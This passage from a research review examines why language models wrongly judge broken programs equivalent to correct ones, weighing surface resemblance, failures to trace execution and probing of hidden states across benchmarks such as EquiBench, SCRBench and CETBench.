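Even this estimate is uncertain. The formula fits a single CodeBLEU effect to equivalent and broken pairs together, so 1.236 is a compromise between the two. Because the correlation was stronger for equivalent pairs, the effect on broken pairs may be smaller. GPT-o4-mini also leans slightly towards rejection, which makes it an odd choice for explaining over-acceptance.

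### Restructured programs

The hypothesis also predicts that models will reject correct programs that look unfamiliar. Li and colleagues found this error in the CUDA and assembly parts of EquiBench, where automatic tools had thoroughly reorganised the code. In one assembly pair, a loop that counts the 1s in a number's binary form becomes a single instruction. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each of four models accepted.

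| Model | CUDA, equivalent | CUDA, broken | Assembly, equivalent | Assembly, broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 27.5 | 9.5 | 69.5 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.0 | 6.0 | 57.5 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.5 | 7.0 | 44.0 | 5.5 |
| o1-mini | 2.5 | 1.0 | 50.0 | 1.5 |

On CUDA, DeepSeek-V3 accepts equivalent and broken pairs at almost the same rate, as a model that judged only by appearance would. Li and colleagues attribute its rejections to how different the paired programs look.

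But the CUDA programs average 437 lines, so a model might also reject a pair because it can't follow the code. Length can't explain rejections of the assembly programs, which are very short, but heavily optimised code is still hard to reason about. Without results on near-copies in the same languages, we can't tell whether models reject these pairs because the code looks unfamiliar or because it is difficult.

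The assembly results also show that appearance plays a limited role. The same automatic search for faster code produced both the equivalent and the broken programs, so both can look very different from the original. o3-mini still accepted 69.5% of the equivalent programs and only 0.5% of the broken ones. It must have used something other than resemblance to the original, though the broken programs may have contained obvious errors.

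The hand-made CUDA test described earlier also counts against the resemblance hypothesis. o3-mini accepted a restructured matrix multiplication even after the team removed a command that synchronizes its threads. The faulty program looked very different from the reference, so the hypothesis predicts that o3-mini would reject it. When the team gave o3-mini a hint about the missing commands, it rejected the faulty versions and correctly explained the problem. The earlier error evidently came from not checking for the commands, rather than from lacking knowledge of what they do. The test covered a single program, so it shows only that such errors happen.

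### The same faults in near-copies and rewrites

CETBench comes closest to filling all four cells because it applies the same kinds of edits to copies and to independently written solutions. The table lists the acceptance rates for broken pairs, along with discrimination ($d'$) and lean ($c$), which are calculated separately for each type of pair.

| Model | Broken copies accepted | Broken independent pairs accepted | $d'$, copies | $d'$, independent | $c$, copies | $c$, independent |
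|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 69.5% | 60.3% | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.3 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 19.0% | 22.6% | 2.8 | 1.3 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 9.5% | 21.6% | 3.5 | 1.3 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.0% | 7.4% | 2.8 | 1.6 | +0.1 | +0.7 |

For all four models, $c$ is 0.5 to 0.8 lower for copies, so they are more biased toward accepting programs that look alike. This is the best evidence that resemblance has some effect. But the three OpenAI models don't make more false acceptances on copies. GPT-5-nano accepts more than twice as many broken pairs when the programs look different as when they are copies, because it is so much better at finding faults in copies that this outweighs its bias.

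The weaker models fit the hypothesis better. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B accepts broken copies more often than broken independent pairs, and so does Mistral-7B (99.8% against 83.5%). But Mistral accepts most of the independent pairs too, so resemblance adds only about 16 points.

GPT-4o's balanced accuracy falls from 89% on copies to 75% on independent pairs, but the edits are probably not the main reason. Mistral-7B accepted 90% of correct independent solutions before any edits and only slightly fewer, 86.5%, after sound edits. The lower $c$ for copies could mean that resemblance makes a model more likely to accept a program, which would be a cause of over-acceptance. But independent solutions are also harder to compare, so the lower $c$ could instead mean that a model rejects pairs it can't match up, which would not explain over-acceptance.

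### Reading the SeqCoBench scores

In 2024, Maveli and colleagues reported that most open models did no better on SeqCoBench than formulas that only count shared text. The details of the score make it doubtful that this result strongly supports the hypothesis, though it could suggest that the models were doing little more than matching text themselves.

The score is average precision. Each method gives every pair a number, and the pairs are ranked from most to least likely to be equivalent. Average precision is high if the equivalent pairs are near the top. The test set has 1,860 equivalent pairs, 850 broken copies with one changed operator or value, and 1,705 pairs of unrelated programs. From these counts we can work out what different strategies would score:

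| Strategy | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Rank the pairs at random | 42 |
| Rank purely by resemblance | 47 |
| Put unrelated programs last, rank the rest at random | 69 |
| Rank perfectly | 100 |

Ranking pairs by resemblance alone does badly because it puts the 850 broken copies, which differ from the original by a single token, above the harmless edits, which change more of the text. Precision at the $k$-th equivalent pair is therefore $k/(850+k)$, which averages about 0.47 over all 1,860 equivalent pairs.

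The text-matching formulas scored between 48 and 55, close to that estimate. Among the eight language models, CodeLlama-7B scored 44, CodeLlama-34B 47 and StarCoder2-15B 51. These scores are about what text matching would produce, but they are also close to random, so they can't show that resemblance misled the models. The two smaller StarCoder2 models scored 34, which is worse than random.

CodeLlama-13B was the exception, scoring 71. A model that could identify unrelated programs but couldn't distinguish breaking edits from harmless ones would get almost exactly that score. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the same benchmark was also consistent with such a model.

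Most of the low scores also improved greatly when Maveli and colleagues added two solved examples to the prompt, one with a harmless edit and one with a breaking edit. StarCoder2-15B rose from 51 to 98 and CodeLlama-34B from 47 to 93. These versions had no training in following instructions, and without the examples they may often have answered poorly because they didn't understand the task. The examples could also have taught them to reject near-copies, which are usually broken in this benchmark.

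### Fine-tuning results with an uncertain direction

Maveli and colleagues also fine-tuned two 7B models with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Each time, they left one kind of edit out of the training and then tested the model on it. Llama2-7B scored 98.7 on unrelated programs but only 0.1 to 3.8 across the kinds of operator and value edits.

The score is the area under a recall curve, which is meant to show what share of the pairs a method gets right as the threshold moves from 0 to 1. The paper treats a high score as good. If that is correct, the model learned to reject unrelated programs but accepted nearly every copy with a small fault, as the hypothesis predicts.

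We can check the direction of the score with BLEU, a formula that measures only text overlap. If a high score means correct refusal, BLEU should score near 100 on unrelated programs, because they share little text, but the paper gives 6.3. If the score is instead the average similarity, so that a low number means refusal, copies with one changed token should score about 95, but the paper gives between 3 and 15 for nearly all of these edits, so neither reading fits both results.

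One calculation that would fit both is an area over only the range between the lowest and highest observed similarity. This area equals the average minus the minimum, so it is small whenever the values are bunched, whether high or low. If the score was calculated this way, 2.7 on operator edits would mean that the model gave nearly all of them the same rating, but it would not show whether the model accepted or rejected them.

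The opposite of the paper's reading is also possible. With unrelated programs left out of training, every remaining broken pair had a tiny change, while the equivalent pairs usually had larger ones. A model could have learned to reject near-copies and accept everything else, including unrelated programs. Until someone checks the calculation, these results are not evidence for or against the hypothesis.

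### One-edit mutants

Mutants are a hard test for the hypothesis because each is nearly identical to its original. In *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested models on Java and C mutants and examined 129 that their best models had misjudged. In one, taken from aircraft collision-avoidance code, the condition `Cur_Vertical_Sep >= MINSEP` had become `Cur_Vertical_Sep == MINSEP`, which is true only when the vertical separation is exactly `MINSEP`, not whenever it is at least that value. The model judged the two versions equivalent, and the team suggests that the similar text around the operator misled it.

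This explanation is a guess about one case. It also can't explain why the model got other mutants right, since those looked just as similar to their originals. The team's classification of the errors points to specific difficulties with the code:

| What the model got wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| Side effects and other language rules, such as `--x` changing the variable itself | 37 |
| Comparisons that overlap only partly, such as `>=` and `==` | 33 |
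| Limits on a variable set by earlier lines | 32 |
| Different calculations that always give the same result | 19 |
| Reversed or opposite comparisons | 8 |

Some of these errors are rejections of equivalent mutants. The judges were small models fine-tuned on mutants, and their published scores imply that in C they accepted 11 of 91 broken mutants and rejected 15 of 453 equivalent ones. In Java, they accepted about 9 of 1,401 broken mutants and rejected about 89 of 249 equivalent ones. They were probably stricter in Java partly because 85% of the Java mutants in the training set were broken.

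General models without such training were even stricter. Shu and colleagues asked them whether the two pieces of code were "semantically equal" and gave them no solved examples. The acceptance rates in the next table are calculated from the paper's precision and recall.

| Model | C, equivalent accepted | C, broken accepted | Java, equivalent accepted | Java, broken accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
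| GPT-4 | 5% | 2% | 9% | 2% |
| Code Llama 7B | 4% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 16% | 4% | 35% | 13% |

These rates are not high in every column, as they should be if resemblance generally led models to accept code. GPT-4 rejected 95% of the equivalent C mutants, although each differed from its original by one small edit. It may have detected the edit and treated it as a change in behaviour. GPT-4.1-nano's strictness on SCRBench fits the same pattern.

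The most striking case is Code Llama 7B, which accepted at most 4% of these near-identical pairs but, in Sun and colleagues' tests, about 97% of broken pairs that different people had written independently. This is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The comparison isn't controlled, because the prompts differed between the two studies and some of the rejections may have been unreadable answers scored as "no". But it shows that a model's over-acceptance on one benchmark need not depend on how alike the programs look.

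### Programs in two languages

Sun and colleagues' data include a controlled comparison. They built same-language and cross-language pairs from the same solutions to the same 500 problems. A C++ program and a Python program share far less text and syntax than two C++ programs do, so if resemblance drives acceptance, models should accept fewer cross-language pairs.

Instead, seven of the nine models accepted more of the broken programs. The largest rise was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's, from 51% to 61%, and some of the others were tiny. Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and CodeLlama-7B already accepted nearly everything, so they had almost no room to rise, but their acceptance didn't fall when most of the shared text was gone. Acceptance of equivalent pairs hardly changed, apart from a drop of about 5 points for CodeLlama-13B.

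GPT-o4-mini is one of the two models that accepted fewer broken pairs across languages, which fits its modest sensitivity to CodeBLEU. It was the only model whose similarity scores the team analysed, so the best-known evidence for the hypothesis may come from a model that isn't typical of the nine models.

### Shared task and algorithm

A defender of the hypothesis could reply that programs in two languages still resemble each other because both attempt the same contest problem, often with the same algorithm. The prompt also includes the problem description, so a model might recognise two solutions to the same task and answer "equivalent" without checking further. Sun and colleagues saw GPT-o4-mini do this in some of the explanations they read. The reply also fits the finding that embedding similarity predicted GPT-o4-mini's false acceptances at least as well as text overlap did.

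This explanation is plausible, but it is a different hypothesis. If sharing a task counts as resemblance, nearly every broken program a reviewer might see resembles the correct one, and the top and bottom rows of the four-cell table become indistinguishable. The new hypothesis needs its own test of whether acceptance falls when the two programs solve different problems.

The results of that test differ between models. Llama-3.1-8B accepted nearly all broken contest pairs, and its SeqCoBench accuracy is consistent with rejecting unrelated programs, so recognising a shared task could explain its errors. Mistral-7B rejected most pairs that solved two different easy problems but accepted most of them when the problems were hard. It may judge by whether the programs share a task when it can recognise the tasks, and answer "yes" when it can't. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B accepted nearly all pairs with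 different tasks, so it needs neither shared text nor a shared purpose to accept a pair, and a general habit of answering "yes" is the simpler explanation.

Even where a model did base its answer on the programs' shared task, the reason is still unclear. Two programs for the same task may not be equivalent, so the model has to work out what each one does. It might not have tried, as the hint to o3-mini suggests, or it might have tried and failed.

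## Does the error come from a failure to trace execution?

The error comes partly from a failure to trace execution, which can happen in two ways. A model may be unable to work out what a program does, or it may be able to but answer without doing so. Asking for written reasoning before the verdict should remove most errors of the second kind but few of the first. Both kinds occur. When a capable model judges a short function immediately, it makes mistakes, but nearly all of them disappear when it reasons first. On long or difficult programs, many errors remain even in models that always reason before answering.

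### A trace by hand

This function should put a separator between neighbouring items of a list. It is a shortened version of one that Gu and colleagues used to test GPT-4:

```python
def intersperse(items, sep):
    out = []
    for i in range(1, len(items)):
        out += [items[i - 1], sep, items[i]]
    return out
```

For the list [5, 6, 3, 2] and the separator 8, the answer should be [5, 8, 6, 8, 3, 8, 2]. Following the variables gives a different result:

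| Pass | `i` | `items[i - 1]` | `items[i]` | `out` after the pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 | [5, 8, 6] |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | [5, 8, 6, 6, 8, 3] |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | [5, 8, 6, 6, 8, 3, 3, 8, 2] |

Each pass adds both neighbours, so every item in the middle of the list appears twice.

The trace exposes the fault only because the list is long enough. With [5, 6], the loop runs once and the function returns [5, 8, 6], which is correct. A model that traced this input perfectly would still have no reason to reject the function. Judging a program therefore requires choosing an input that could expose a fault and then tracing the code on that input. Most experiments on tracing test only the second skill.

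Gu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the output of their version of the function with the longer list, and it wrote out each step. It got the first pass right. For the second, it correctly stated that the function appends 6, 8 and 3, but it gave the new list as [5, 8, 6, 8, 3], which is how the correct answer begins. GPT-4 tried to trace the program, but its mistake brought the result closer to what a working function would output.

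### Predicting what near-miss programs do

The slip was part of a larger 2024 experiment in which Gu and colleagues asked models to predict the output of "counterfeits", plausible but wrong programs that other models had written, on a given input. They removed the task description, discarded programs that needed long runs or heavy arithmetic, and checked the rest by hand. This left seven sets of 694 to 1,964 examples each. In the prompt, they told the models to give the actual output even if the function was wrong, and included the example of a function called `add_one` that adds 2.

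A counterfeit still gives the right output on some inputs. Models predicted a counterfeit's output much better on those inputs than on inputs where it was wrong. When it was wrong, models other than GPT-4 often predicted the output a correct program would give, sometimes more often than they predicted the actual output. GPT-4 made this error much less often, but still on a sizeable number of examples.

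Inputs that expose a bug may also be harder to trace, since many are unusual cases. That would explain more errors, but not why the wrong answers so often match what a correct program returns. A better objection is that some functions return only True or False, so when such a function is wrong on an input, any wrong prediction automatically matches the correct program's output. This must inflate the effect somewhat, but it can't explain the effect in functions that return lists, such as `intersperse`.

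The models had no description, but the code still contained the function's name and sometimes comments. GPT-4 ignored the code of one search function and followed its comments. For another function, it correctly noted that Python's `zip` stops at the end of the shorter list, but then gave the output a correct program would have produced.

These results mostly support the view that models can't trace execution, at least for the open models of the time. Many failed even when given the input and asked directly to execute the code. Written reasoning didn't help CodeLlama or DeepSeek-Coder predict outputs, though it helped GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Written reasoning also slightly improved accuracy at judging correctness in most settings.

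### Newer models and unfamiliar inputs

Some current models trace short functions almost perfectly. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) took 684 functions from CRUXEval, a public benchmark of short Python functions with one input each, and generated ten new inputs for each function. They also collected inputs that make the functions crash. The last two columns show how often each model named the right error, first with the benchmark's usual prompt and then with one that mentioned exceptions (Python's term for such errors).

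| Model | Original inputs | New inputs | Crashes, usual prompt | Crashes, exceptions mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 48.6% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 72.0% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 14.8% | 80.6% |

Gemini 3 Pro predicted every output correctly for 97% of the functions. GPT-5.2 did so for only 56%, although it was nearly perfect on the original inputs. Renaming variables or rewriting the code without changing its behaviour also reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy to about 76%.

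GPT-5.2 may have partly memorized the published answers. When Spiess and colleagues used a longer prompt with questions about types and exceptions, its accuracy on the original inputs dropped from 99% to 76%, the same as on the new ones. An ability to trace those functions shouldn't depend so much on the prompt's wording. They also ran every model on its default settings, so the models may have done different amounts of reasoning before answering. That could explain why the smaller GPT-5 nano did better on new inputs than GPT-5.2.

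Part of the improvement in the crash results probably comes from allowing a crash as an answer, since the usual prompt demanded a plain value and left no obvious way to report one. The results are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that models can find an error but don't check for it unless asked. Models could still fail to check for crashes in code review, where a model that compares ordinary outputs might never consider an input that crashes only one of the two programs.

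Tracing also gets harder as a run gets longer. The average accuracy of the study's 14 models fell from 59% on runs with at most one decision, such as an `if` or another turn of a loop, to 34% on runs with more than 27. Gemini 3 Pro showed no such decline.

### Reasoning before the verdict

SCRBench gives the strongest evidence that models sometimes answer too early. Saghatchian and colleagues ran Qwen3-235B with and without an instruction to reason step by step. One task was to judge whether two short functions were equivalent. The other was to pick, from the benchmark's list of nine edits, the one that had changed the behaviour in a broken pair. The table shows the model's accuracy without a solved example in the prompt.

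| Number of edits | Equivalence, answer only | Equivalence, reasoning first | Naming the edit, answer only | Naming the edit, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.3% | 100.0% | 93.8% | 100.0% |
| 2 | 91.8% | 99.6% | 52.4% | 92.7% |
| 3 | 88.1% | 99.6% | 29.1% | 92.2% |
| 4 | 82.6% | 99.6% | 24.0% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 79.3% | 99.3% | 18.2% | 91.3% |
| All | 88.02% | 99.60% | 43.51% | 93.51% |

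Without reasoning, the model's accuracy on both tasks fell as harmless edits accumulated around the fault, but with reasoning it hardly fell after the second edit. The model could evidently do the task and usually failed because it answered without reasoning first. The false acceptance rate could have been as high as 24% without reasoning, but at most 0.8% with it.

The naming task also shows that a model may correctly reject a broken program without being able to name the edit that broke it. With five edits, Qwen3-235B must have rejected at least 59% of the broken programs to reach its 79.3% accuracy, even if it made no mistakes on the equivalent ones. Yet it named the harmful edit in only 18% of the broken programs. A model that knew only which four edits alter behaviour and picked one at random would be right 25% of the time.

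Reasoning doesn't close this gap for every model. When reasoning first, Mistral-Small-24B judged equivalence correctly for 94.7% of pairs but named the harmful edit for only 54.4% of the broken ones, while GPT-OSS-120B named it for 97.1%. Llama-3.1-8B named it for 22.7% overall, and its rate fell from 70.9% with one edit to 3.3% with five, so it seems unable to do the task even when it can reason before answering.

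Saghatchian and colleagues' results don't prove that the models execute the code internally. A model could list the differences between the two texts and judge whether each one matters. It would need to know what each operator does, but it wouldn't need to trace the code on a particular input.

On EquiBench, Li and colleagues found almost no benefit from the same kind of instruction:

| Model | Answer only | "Let's think step by step" |
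|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 71.5% | 71.9% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.2% | 60.2% |

Yet the three most accurate models on this benchmark were all reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length before answering. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 78.0%, DeepSeek-R1 73.5% and o1-mini 71.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the other models, scored 65.6%. DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model, by 5 to 11 points in every category. But QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, scored only 60.3%, so this kind of training isn't always enough.

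No experiment has isolated why the instruction helped so much on SCRBench and not on EquiBench, so the explanation here is inference. The difference in programs probably matters most. SCRBench uses beginners' exercises, while EquiBench's C and CUDA programs run to hundreds of lines, too long to trace in a short written answer. In SCRBench, a model can also line up the two programs and check each difference, which is hard when a compiler has reorganised the code or two people have written it independently.

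The models differ too. Qwen3-235B is newer than the four in the EquiBench comparison, and its developers may have trained it more on written reasoning. The instruction to reason adds little for o1-mini, which reasons without it.

EquiBench's prompts may also have encouraged models to judge programs without checking them. In one version, the models saw four solved examples with explanations. One explanation reads, in full, "Program 1 is bubble sort, and Program 2 is insertion sort", followed by the answer YES. It names the two algorithms without checking either, and a model that reasons this way has little chance of finding a fault. Adding explanations to the examples lowered DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 66.9% to 62.5% and GPT-4o's from 66.5% to 62.7%. These drops were larger than those the instruction caused without examples.

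### What went wrong in GPT-o4-mini's errors

Sun and colleagues read the explanations behind GPT-o4-mini's persistent errors on contest programs. Of the original 81 errors, step-by-step reasoning corrected nine and 17 came from faulty labels, which left 55 real errors. Between 37 and 46 of those were false acceptances, depending on how many of the nine corrected errors were also false acceptances.

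| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| Missed a detail of the implementation, such as how a variable changes | 21 |
| Misunderstood a language feature or built-in function | 11 |
| Concluded too early, because the two programs seemed to use the same approach | 11 |
| Misread a key property of the algorithm | 6 |
| Lacked mathematical or problem-specific knowledge | 5 |
| Misunderstood what "equivalent" means | 1 |

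The 11 premature conclusions are errors in which the model didn't trace execution. In one, GPT-o4-mini noted that both programs built their answer greedily, step by step, and accepted them without checking whether the answers matched.

The 21 missed details look more like failed attempts. For example, two programs both collected the prime factors of a number x. One divided x by each factor it found, which could expose further factors, while the other left x unchanged. GPT-o4-mini described the shared plan correctly but overlooked this difference. Writing down the value of x after each step would have revealed it.

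The 17 knowledge failures in the table (11, 5 and 1) fit neither version well, because even a careful trace goes wrong if it relies on an incorrect rule about the language. In one case, a program searched a sorted list with Java's `binarySearch`, which may return any matching position when the list contains duplicates. The model's answer relied on it returning a particular position.

The counts are rough, and the team didn't measure how often two people would sort the cases the same way. The prompt asked GPT-o4-mini to think first, but the answer format put the verdict before the explanation, so an explanation may not describe the reasoning that led to the verdict. In a case labeled "premature conclusion", the model could have reasoned privately at length and then written only a short summary.

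Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash shared 24 of the 81 errors, though some of those may come from faulty labels. Opus alone was right on 17 cases, 14 of which were reasoning failures by GPT-o4-mini. Gemini alone was right on 12, six of which were knowledge failures. The models seem to have somewhat different weaknesses, but the numbers are too small to establish this.

### The missing synchronisation commands

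In a small experiment described earlier, o3-mini had the necessary knowledge but didn't use it. The test program, written in CUDA, multiplies a matrix by a vector. Its parallel threads copy 32 numbers into shared memory, wait for each other, use the numbers, and wait again before copying the next 32. When Li and colleagues removed either wait command, o3-mini accepted the faulty program. It rejected both faulty versions after a hint.

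Both waits are necessary. Without the first, a thread can read a number that another thread hasn't copied yet. Without the second, a fast thread can overwrite numbers that a slower one still needs.

The hint revealed much of the answer because it mentioned removed synchronisation commands. A fairer test would give the same hint with an intact program, to see whether o3-mini would reject that too. But o3-mini explained both faults correctly, which is hard to do by guessing.

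An ordinary trace wouldn't necessarily have caught these faults, because the faulty programs give the right output if you follow the threads in step, one line at a time. To find the faults, you have to consider what happens when one thread gets ahead of the others. As with `intersperse`, the model needed to consider the right case as well as follow the code.

### Asking for a proof

Tracing a single input cannot show that two programs are equivalent, because that requires an argument covering every input. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) tested whether models could give such an argument. They gave five models 200 pairs of equivalent programs in two small invented languages, and asked first for a verdict with an informal explanation and then for a proof that a computer could check.

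To write the proof, a model divides the two programs into matching pieces and makes a claim about each pair of pieces:

$$\{P\}\; A_1 \sim A_2\; \{Q\}$$

The claim $\{P\}\; A_1 \sim A_2\; \{Q\}$ means that if the variables of the two programs satisfy condition $P$ before $A_1$ and $A_2$ run, they satisfy $Q$ afterwards. If a second claim $\{R\}\; B_1 \sim B_2\; \{S\}$ covers the next pieces, the two claims can be combined only if $Q$ implies $R$. For a pair of loops, the model must find a relation between the two programs that holds at the start of every pass. A checker verifies that the claims fit together, and an automatic solver tests the conditions. The model may also assume a claim without showing why it is true, and the solver then checks it.

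One pair in the paper computes a row of pixels in an image of the Mandelbrot set. The original program resets x and y to zero at the end of each pixel, and the optimised one resets them at the start of the next. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly judged the two equivalent, but its informal explanation wrongly stated that x and y were the same in both programs at the start of every pass of the outer loop. In a run that Wang and colleagues worked through, the second pass begins with x at 0 in one program and 5 in the other. Opus found a correct relation later, when the proof format required it to derive this step. That relation has a separate case for when only one program has reset x and y.

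The next table averages the results over both languages. The first column shows how often a model predicted the outputs of both programs on one given input. The last column shows how much of the code the model left to assumptions in proofs that passed on the first attempt.

| Model | Both outputs right | Verdict right | First proof accepted | Code left to assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 99.5% | 100% | 94% | 16% |
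| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.5% | 91% | 54.5% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 63.5% | 86.5% | 53% | 77% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 78% | 78.5% | 40.5% | 94% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 93.5% | 97% | 40% | 94% |

Across all models, 90.6% of the verdicts were right, but only 56.4% of the first proofs passed. Qwen3.8-27B traced single runs well and almost always gave the right verdict, but 50 of its 80 accepted proofs assumed the whole result, which the solver then confirmed.

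A proof can fail for reasons other than poor reasoning. Of the 436 rejected first attempts, the checker couldn't parse 170. Another 159 contained a step that broke the rules of the format, 61 failed a check on a particular claim or connection, and 46 proved something other than the required result. With feedback from the checker, the acceptance rate rose to 79.7% overall and to 97.5% for Opus, so many models could do better than their first attempts showed.

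GLM-5.3's arguments often relied on false assumptions, which appeared in 22% of the attempts that contained any. GPT-6-Luna's arguments more often failed because it connected true claims incorrectly. This happened in 23 of the 161 attempts where all its assumptions were true, usually because one step didn't establish what the next one required. The solver refuted 11.8% of assumed claims about loops, compared with 5.3% of other assumed claims.

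These results provide little direct evidence about false acceptance, because all 200 pairs are equivalent. A model that always answered "equivalent" would get every verdict right, so some of the high verdict scores could come from over-acceptance. In a separate check, the models judged individual claims from their own proofs. They accepted 27 of the 411 claims that the solver refuted, and this 6.6% is the closest figure to a false acceptance rate.

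### When the rules of the language change

If models follow the code, they should also be able to follow it in a language with unusual rules if the prompt explains those rules. In one of Wang and colleagues' two languages, an `if` or `while` block runs when its condition is false. The models still predicted both outputs correctly for 82% of pairs, down from 89%, but the measure of agreement between the steps they reported and the real ones fell from 97% to 78%. GPT-6-Luna's verdicts fell most, from 91% to 66% correct.

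*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) tested unfamiliar rules separately from misleading ones. Models were given the full rules of a small language and asked whether a program would run or stop with an error, such as a division by zero. If there was an error, they also had to name the rule the program broke. In one condition, new symbols such as ★ replaced the usual ones. In the other, familiar symbols swapped meanings, so that + meant subtraction and * meant division. The table gives accuracy on short programs adapted from human-written ones, with the rules written in one of the paper's two notations.

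| Model | Usual symbols | New symbols | Exchanged meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B, answer only | 90% | 32% | 75% |
| Ministral 3 14B, reasoning first | 99% | 91% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, answer only | 70% | 39% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, reasoning first | 99% | 72% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen-32B (reasoning model) | 99% | 98% | 77% |

DeepSeek-Qwen-32B lost almost nothing when the symbols were new, so it could apply rules it had never seen. It lost 22 points when familiar symbols had swapped meanings. Ministral nearly overcame its difficulty with new symbols when it reasoned before answering, but its results with swapped meanings barely improved. These models can follow the rules they are given, but they revert to the usual ones when the code looks familiar.

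One type of error may account for much of the drop in scores. When the symbols' meanings are exchanged, a division by zero is written as a multiplication by zero, such as `3045 * 0`, which is harmless in ordinary code. Marinov and colleagues found that models missed this error more often than with the usual symbols. It occurs in a sixth of the programs, so a model that missed every case and made no other mistake would score 83%, not far above the 77% to 81% that the best models reached. If this error does explain much of the drop, most of these mistakes are false acceptances caused by reading the code in the usual way.

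Marinov and colleagues also report that judging invalid programs to be valid was among the most common mistakes. It accounted for 695 of DeepSeek-Qwen-32B's 822 errors on programs that a model had translated from C++. But five out of six programs in the test were invalid, so this count isn't evidence that the model leans towards acceptance. DeepSeek-Qwen-32B accepted about 14% of the invalid programs and may have rejected up to 13% of the valid ones.

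The effect was larger on long programs. On randomly generated programs, with a median of 786 lines instead of 19, DeepSeek-Qwen-32B scored 89% with the usual symbols, 68% with new ones and 58% when the symbols' meanings were swapped. All the models in this study are open and fairly small, so the strongest current models may do better.

### How much each version explains

Comparing error rates with and without reasoning gives a rough idea of how many mistakes come from answering too early. Reasoning first cut Qwen3-235B's error rate on short functions from 12.0% to 0.4%, preventing about 97% of its errors. On EquiBench's longer programs, DeepSeek-R1 made only 24% fewer errors than DeepSeek-V3, and its extra training may account for some of that. Asking GPT-o4-mini, which reasons anyway, to reason step by step corrected nine of 81 persistent errors. When Bansal and colleagues told models that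 a program they had accepted was buggy, the models could demonstrate the bug in about a third of cases.

Answering too early therefore explains most errors that capable models make when they give an immediate verdict on short code, but only a minority of the errors that reasoning models make on hard programs. For CodeLlama and the other open models of 2023 and 2024, an inability to trace execution is the better explanation, since they failed even when the prompt supplied the input and asked only for the output.

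The strongest recent models, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-6.1-Sol, trace a short program on a given input almost without error, so tracing is no longer the main obstacle for them. Their remaining mistakes on short code more likely come from not considering the input that exposes the bug. Running the code would remove tracing errors, but someone would still have to choose that input.

A failure to trace doesn't by itself explain why a model *accepts* broken code. A model that can't tell what a program does could just as well reject it, as GPT-4.1-nano usually does. Poor tracing lowers discrimination ($d'$), while the lean towards accepting or rejecting ($c$) depends on how the model answers when it is unsure. The pull towards familiar behaviour does favour acceptance, because if a model traces a broken program as though it were the correct one, the outputs it predicts for the two programs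 match and "equivalent" seems to be the right answer.

A direct test would use broken pairs, each with an input that exposes its fault. The model would judge each pair and, in a separate query, predict what both programs return for that input. If a failure to trace execution causes over-acceptance, the model should predict identical outputs mainly for the pairs it accepts. If it predicts different outputs for a pair it accepted, it could have found the fault but didn't consider an input that exposes it when judging the pair.

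## What a model's internal states show about code it accepts

When a model accepts a broken program, either its internal states contain no sign of the fault, or they contain one that doesn't affect the answer. A developer could read an unused sign directly, but if there is no sign, the model has to do more work, such as tracing the code before it answers. Nobody has settled which of these is true for equivalence judgements. In the closest experiment, models judged programs they had written themselves. When the programming language changed, their internal states added little to what their answers already showed.

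### Reading a model's internal states

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand of them, called a hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these numbers to predict a property of the input, such as whether a program passes its tests:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

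Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ holds one weight for each number in $h$, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. The model stays unchanged. A probe only adds up weighted numbers, so it can't work out what a program does. If it succeeds on programs it wasn't trained on, the model must already have computed the property, or something correlated with it.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few "features" from a list of many thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing. Researchers can look for features that are more active for incorrect programs. They can also steer the model by adding a multiple of a feature to its hidden states as it runs, then check whether the output changes.

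Most of these studies report an AUC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen correct program above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a bias towards accepting code doesn't affect it.

### What a successful probe can miss

A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain information that predicts the label. That information may be unrelated to the fault, and the model may not use it.

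Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, trained a probe to predict whether the small model Qwen3-4B would solve each of 444 contest problems. The probe used the hidden state at the end of the prompt and reached an AUC of 0.881. The model had not written any code at that point, so the probe can't have detected a fault in a program.

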